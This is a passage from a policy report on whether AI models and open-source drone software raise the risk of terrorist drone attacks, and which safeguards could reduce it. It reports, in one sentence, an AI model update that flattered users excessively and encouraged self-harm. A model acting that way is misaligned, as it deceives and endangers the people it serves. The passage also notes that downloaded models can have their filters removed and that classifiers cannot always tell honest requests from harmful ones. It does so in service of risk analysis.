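The need for secrecy makes all of this harder. Recruiting an engineer improves the weapon but also adds a person who might talk, boast online or turn out to be an informant. AI models could let a cell do without some of its specialists. The small Russian team that used Claude for its swarm made quick progress, but it had no obvious need to hide from its own government.

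Attackers also have easier options. Knives and cars are cheap, need no testing and give the police little to notice beforehand. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, a 2017 debate about the film in The Conversation, one expert asked why anyone would go to the expense and trouble of making a lethal micro-drone. Most terrorists have no good reason to, which fits with guns and bombs still accounting for most attacks.

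A drone can have propaganda value even if it is a poor weapon. According to War on the Rocks, Islamic State's newsletter celebrated a drone attack in 2017 as "a new source of horror for the apostates!" A group might want to be the first to use a "killer robot" for the same reason. The attack could frighten people even if it killed fewer of them than a man with a rifle would.

### How alarmed are terrorism researchers?

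In CSIS's July 2026 assessment, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on attack planning to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". They argue that violence is difficult and that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor preparation or bad logistics, none of which AI can eliminate. They predict a modest increase in the competence of low-level attackers rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks. However, they take drones seriously and warn that terrorists could use off-the-shelf image analysis software to identify targets.

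History gives some support to this view. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Bush administration feared terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction. Since then, terrorists have only experimented with crude versions that killed few people. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise a habit in terrorism research of treating extremists as fast and skilled adopters of any new technology.

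Other researchers are more worried. *On the Horizon*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that better drone components keep lowering the barriers for extremists, and that AI-assisted targeting could make attacks by fast first-person-view drones much more precise and damaging. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that analysts think the jihadist movement can no longer mount attacks as sophisticated as those of 2001, but that advanced technologies now pose equally dangerous threats. Juelich presents Boko Haram's use of AI in combat and daily operations as just the start.

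These assessments conflict less than they seem. CSIS's prediction and the evidence from Boko Haram are mostly about chatbots that help people plan. The West Point article is about what AI on a drone could do if a group managed to install it. Nuclear and biological weapons are also an imperfect precedent for the sceptics, because a terrorist can't buy most of a nuclear weapon, whereas the drone, autopilot and vision software are all on sale or free.

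The sceptics are probably right about the next few years, at least for mass attacks, because getting explosives, testing weapons and keeping the work secret are bigger obstacles than software. Their case is weaker for a single crude weapon built by a competent team in a war zone. Such a team may already have explosives, a place to fly and people who know drones, so software could be one of the few things it still lacks.

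## Does open release increase the risk, and what could reduce it?

Open release has probably made crude drone weapons easier to build. Releasing another version of a free autopilot now adds little risk, because people all over the world already have capable copies. The risk from new open-weight AI models is harder to judge, because they keep getting better at engineering work that a small group may lack the skills to do.

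### Why Righetti and Boulanin want caution but not closure

Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms control researcher, wrote their January 2026 paper mainly for roboticists. Robotics has much less guidance on dangerous research than nuclear physics or biology. For example, the biology preprint server bioRxiv screens papers for security risks before posting them, and Righetti and Boulanin found nothing comparable for robotics.

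Openness lowers barriers because a newcomer can start from work that others have already finished and debugged. Several of the paper's examples involve armies. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a free toolkit for civilian robots, now has a military offshoot called ROS-M, and the American and Chinese militaries have both reportedly used Meta's open Llama models. Righetti and Boulanin use such examples to show that open work can be used in ways its developers never intended, though they don't treat all military use as misuse.

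How easily someone can misuse published work depends a lot on its maturity. Readers of a theoretical paper on drone swarms still have to write the program, test it and work out why it fails. A mature, documented software package spares them most of that work, which makes it more "misuse ready". The same documentation also makes the package useful to a rescue team. The risk also depends on the subject matter. Someone could hurt a patient with an open-source surgical robot, but Righetti and Boulanin rate drone flight software as riskier because people can misuse it more directly and on a larger scale.

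They suggest comparing such cases with a risk matrix. The developer scores the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 3, does the same for its severity, and multiplies the two. If flight software scores 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, the product is 6, and the developer should reduce the risk. A theoretical paper on swarms might score 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, giving 3. The matrix's grid marks a 3 as medium risk, but its key marks it as low. This matters for terrorism because an unlikely but severe attack also scores 3.

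Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap starts with teaching dual-use risks in ordinary robotics courses instead of separate ethics classes. Funders, journals and conferences would reward researchers who assess the risks of their own work. For high-risk material, the community would screen papers before publication and check who wants certain code and why, as gene synthesis companies already do with customers. Roboticists would also agree on which uses are off limits and write these red lines into their terms of use. Righetti and Boulanin also want somebody to keep a systematic record of real misuse, which would help replace much of the guesswork with evidence.

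Righetti and Boulanin think indiscriminate closure would be "a very damaging response". Open papers and code let researchers check each other's results, speed up development, and give people outside rich laboratories access to the state of the art. Instead of closing everything off, developers can leave out problematic details or release a less capable version. Righetti and Boulanin would rather roboticists adopted such limits themselves than wait for a public backlash and clumsy regulation. The plan is hard to enforce because most of it depends on goodwill, and a project that ignored it would lose little.

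### What does one more release add?

The matrix scores the total risk of a piece of software, so it would give the next version of ArduPilot roughly the same score as the first, even though the next version will replace a free autopilot that people already have.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what the alternatives already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test of it for general AI models. An analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without the release, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release adds risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.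 In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a considerable amount in fake sexual images of real people.

None of those cases involved drones, but the same test applies to them. Suppose an armed group wants to build a crude autonomous weapon, and a free autopilot project releases a new version. Without that release, the group would still have last year's version and ordinary camera drones, and it would face the same police and explosives laws. The marginal risk of the new version is probably close to zero, because it is hard to think of an attack that only this version would make possible. The same is true of one more general-purpose detector for cars and people. A tested, documented package that performed all the functions of an autonomous weapon would add far more risk, but no ordinary civilian project has a reason to publish one.

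The marginal risk test can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because the baseline rises with each one. If each release makes an attacker 10% more capable than the last one did, ten releases multiply the attacker's capability by about 2.6, but a developer who compares each release only with its predecessor would see only minor increases. The test also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, so a release with some marginal risk may still be worth making.

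### New open-weight models

Unlike a new autopilot, a new language model may do things no free software could do before. An autopilot only flies the vehicle, while a capable model can write new code, adapt an existing autopilot and help find out why a test failed.

OpenAI used a version of the marginal risk test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether it advanced what models could do in biology and hacking. The comparison is sensible, but once one company has released a dangerous model, every later company can truthfully report that its own adds little risk.

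The comparison also did not cover drones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the largest gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. In Anthropic's simulated drone test a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models. The gap varies by task, so a developer would have to test weapons engineering separately to know what a release adds there. An open-weight model as good as Opus 5 would add much more than Kimi K3, and recent progress suggests that someone will release one.

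Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than developers of closed models do, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Their recommendation is more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. They also note that the largest models need expensive computers and expertise to run and adapt, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. A small terrorist cell may therefore get less from a leading open-weight model than its test scores suggest.

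### Can anyone take it back?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update that OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do that with the largest gpt-oss model, which people download more than three million times a month. Developers of open-weight models also can't see what most users do with them. Both problems also apply to open-source autopilots. If ArduPilot's developers deleted its code, armed groups could keep using the copies they already had.

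The control that companies keep over closed models is useful but limited. Anthropic found and banned the weapons developers in Yemen and Russia, but the Yemeni cell had already tested a rocket. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer, because its safety depends on how well the company's defences work. Still, Anthropic had a chance to notice both projects and cut off their access.

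Developers have sometimes stopped work altogether. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, one of the best-known free object detectors, announced in February 2020 that he had given up computer vision research. He wrote that military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in *Code No Evil*. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) adds that he was responding to a discussion about NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun asking authors to describe the wider effects of their work. Such a description is much like the risk assessment Righetti and Boulanin propose.

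The Decoder reported that Redmon would not make a fourth version of YOLO. Other researchers made one, and the encyclopedia article *You Only Look Once* lists versions up to YOLOv12 by 2025. Redmon's decision may have been right as a matter of conscience, but it didn't make detectors less available.

Something similar happened with BLHeli_32, a closed program that manufacturers paid a Norwegian company to license. It was the dominant software for controlling the motors of FPV drones. Hackaday's *The End Of BLHeli_32* reports that the company gave up the business, citing illegal military use of its software by sanctioned countries such as Russia. The company could end its own involvement and legal exposure, but this probably left few drone makers without working motors, because an open-source program called AM32 could already replace BLHeli_32 in most cases.

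### Why open-source licences don't forbid weapons

A project could ban weapons use in its licence, but the licence would then no longer be open source by the usual definition. That definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, does not allow a licence to bar people from using the software in a particular field. The project would have to stop calling itself open source, and some companies and other projects would stop building on its code.

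Changing the licence would also be difficult. ArduPilot's GNU licence lets users remove most extra restrictions added to it, and new terms would need the agreement of many copyright holders. Existing copies would keep their old terms.

Righetti and Boulanin still see some value in licences that prohibit certain uses, because a developer could sue violators or deny them updates. This could work against an identifiable company with something to lose, but the threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

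Export rules have a similar gap. They can require a government licence to send dual-use technology abroad, and Righetti and Boulanin expect roboticists to have to check whether their own work counts as dual-use. But the American rules for dual-use goods generally exclude published software, and the EU exempts software that is available without restrictions on passing it on. Rules for military items are stricter, so publishing software made specifically for weapons can still be illegal. These exemptions protect open science, but they also leave free autopilots barely affected by export controls. The controls affect makers of closed products more. DroneTrest's *Important Update*, a notice from a drone shop, says that BLHeli_32's owner shut down partly because of strict export controls.

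### The autopilot projects disagree about weapons

ArduPilot's code of conduct treats knowingly designing, testing or using armed systems that run ArduPilot as unacceptable behaviour, even outside the project, and the project's leaders can permanently ban a contributor for it. The project has since written guidelines that prohibit AI coding assistants from ever generating code that supports weaponisation.

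ArduPilot's developers seem to know that these rules have limited reach. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a team member called military use regrettable and conceded that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. He wrote that the team could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise such uses. Another participant said he was selective about whom he helped. Refusing to help may matter more than it sounds, because beginners with strange problems often depend on experienced volunteers, though AI models are reducing that dependence.

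The Dronecode Foundation, which hosts PX4, by contrast started work in May 2026 on a military extension of MAVLink, the protocol that drones, ground stations and attached equipment use to exchange messages. The early plans include messages for targeting and engagement, according to the foundation's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink-Military Working Group in Washington, D.C*. Its *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that teams from 14 companies tried out the standard in July. PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, backs it as a way to give soldiers equipment that works together. The specification will be open to everyone, but a common standard mainly helps armies that buy from many suppliers and is of little use to a terrorist cell with one drone.

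Hardware makers have also taken positions. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* says that the company, which makes autopilot circuit boards, doesn't sell products for use in weapons. iFlight (2024), a maker of FPV drones, also opposes combat use but says it can't influence what happens once a product leaves its control. Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, wrote on Robohub that it had joined Boston Dynamics, Unitree and others in pledging not to weaponise general-purpose robots. Such pledges keep reputable firms from openly helping to build weapons, but they do much less to prevent resale or secret modification.

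### Gates, stages and safeguards

Checking people's identity before they download code can only work for material that isn't public yet, so it would be pointless for ArduPilot. It might make sense for a new dataset or trained model with an obvious military use and few civilian ones. The objection is that somebody has to decide what to restrict, and Righetti and Boulanin themselves worry that companies or governments would use the rules as an excuse to close off research.

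Staged release suits new AI models better. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer a model through a controlled service first, and to publish its weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. This would give a company time to notice groups like the Yemeni cell. However, the absence of harm during that period is weak evidence of safety if would-be attackers are waiting to download the weights, and a competitor may publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

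When people use a closed model through a company's service, the company can apply safeguards. Anthropic has added classifiers, which are programs that detect and block misuse, to stop the kinds of surveillance and weapons work it found. But honest and harmful requests can look alike. Filming drones also track people, so a strict filter will block some requests from filmmakers and students.

People who download a model can remove its filters and retrain it. Casper and colleagues see more promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which has reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats. They call it an open question whether filtering the data can work when a harmful skill is closely tied to useful ones. Drone engineering is probably a bad candidate, because a model that knew nothing about tracking objects or steering vehicles would be of little use to a robotics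 student.

### Explosives, sales and drone defences

Controls on explosives work regardless of where the software came from. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025) predicts that terrorists in Australia would have great trouble getting military-grade explosives. These controls are probably the most valuable existing protection in peaceful countries, and governments can keep them strong without agreeing about open source. They are far less effective in war zones such as the Sahel and Yemen.

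The Strategist also recommends licences for drone buyers, records that link each drone to its purchaser, and limits on bulk purchases. These limits would be most useful against swarms, but they would also burden farmers and light-show companies, and people can build drones from parts. On sanctions, TechRadar's *Tiny European chips power thousands of lethal Russian drones* found a website linked to a sanctioned company still selling drone products worldwide, and concluded that a single ban may slow such suppliers without stopping them.

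Governments can also regulate the drones themselves. American, European and Japanese rules require many drones to broadcast their identity, and some drones contain software that keeps them out of restricted areas. Paterson and Khalil want countries to keep drones without working safety features off their markets, though they admit that malicious users can disable these features. DJI, which has about 70% of the consumer market, announced in November 2025 that it would replace its hard flight restrictions with warnings. Identification rules may still help the police, because if most legitimate drones identify themselves, an unidentified drone near a stadium deserves attention.

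For 3D-printed parts, Paterson and Khalil propose a shared list of designs that file-sharing sites and printers would block, as some already do for guns. But most drone parts have innocent uses, so the list would have to be short and would miss a lot.

If prevention fails, somebody has to stop the drone in the air. Defences can work against drones with any software, and a US law passed in December 2025 gives local police more power to use them. But each system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, and according to Paterson and Khalil, no single type handles every threat. A city can protect a stadium for an afternoon, but not every market and railway station. A drone that police bring down over a crowd may also injure people below.

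### What a treaty could do

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. They agreed on some general principles in 2019, but Righetti and Boulanin write that governments remain widely divided over what to prohibit. The obvious objection to a treaty is that terrorists won't obey it.

That objection holds for homemade weapons but is weaker for the danger that worried Stuart Russell most, in which armies mass-produce small autonomous weapons and some reach terrorists. A treaty limiting production would leave fewer for terrorists to steal, buy or receive from a friendly government, but only if the main producers joined and other governments could check that they complied. Checking is difficult because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.
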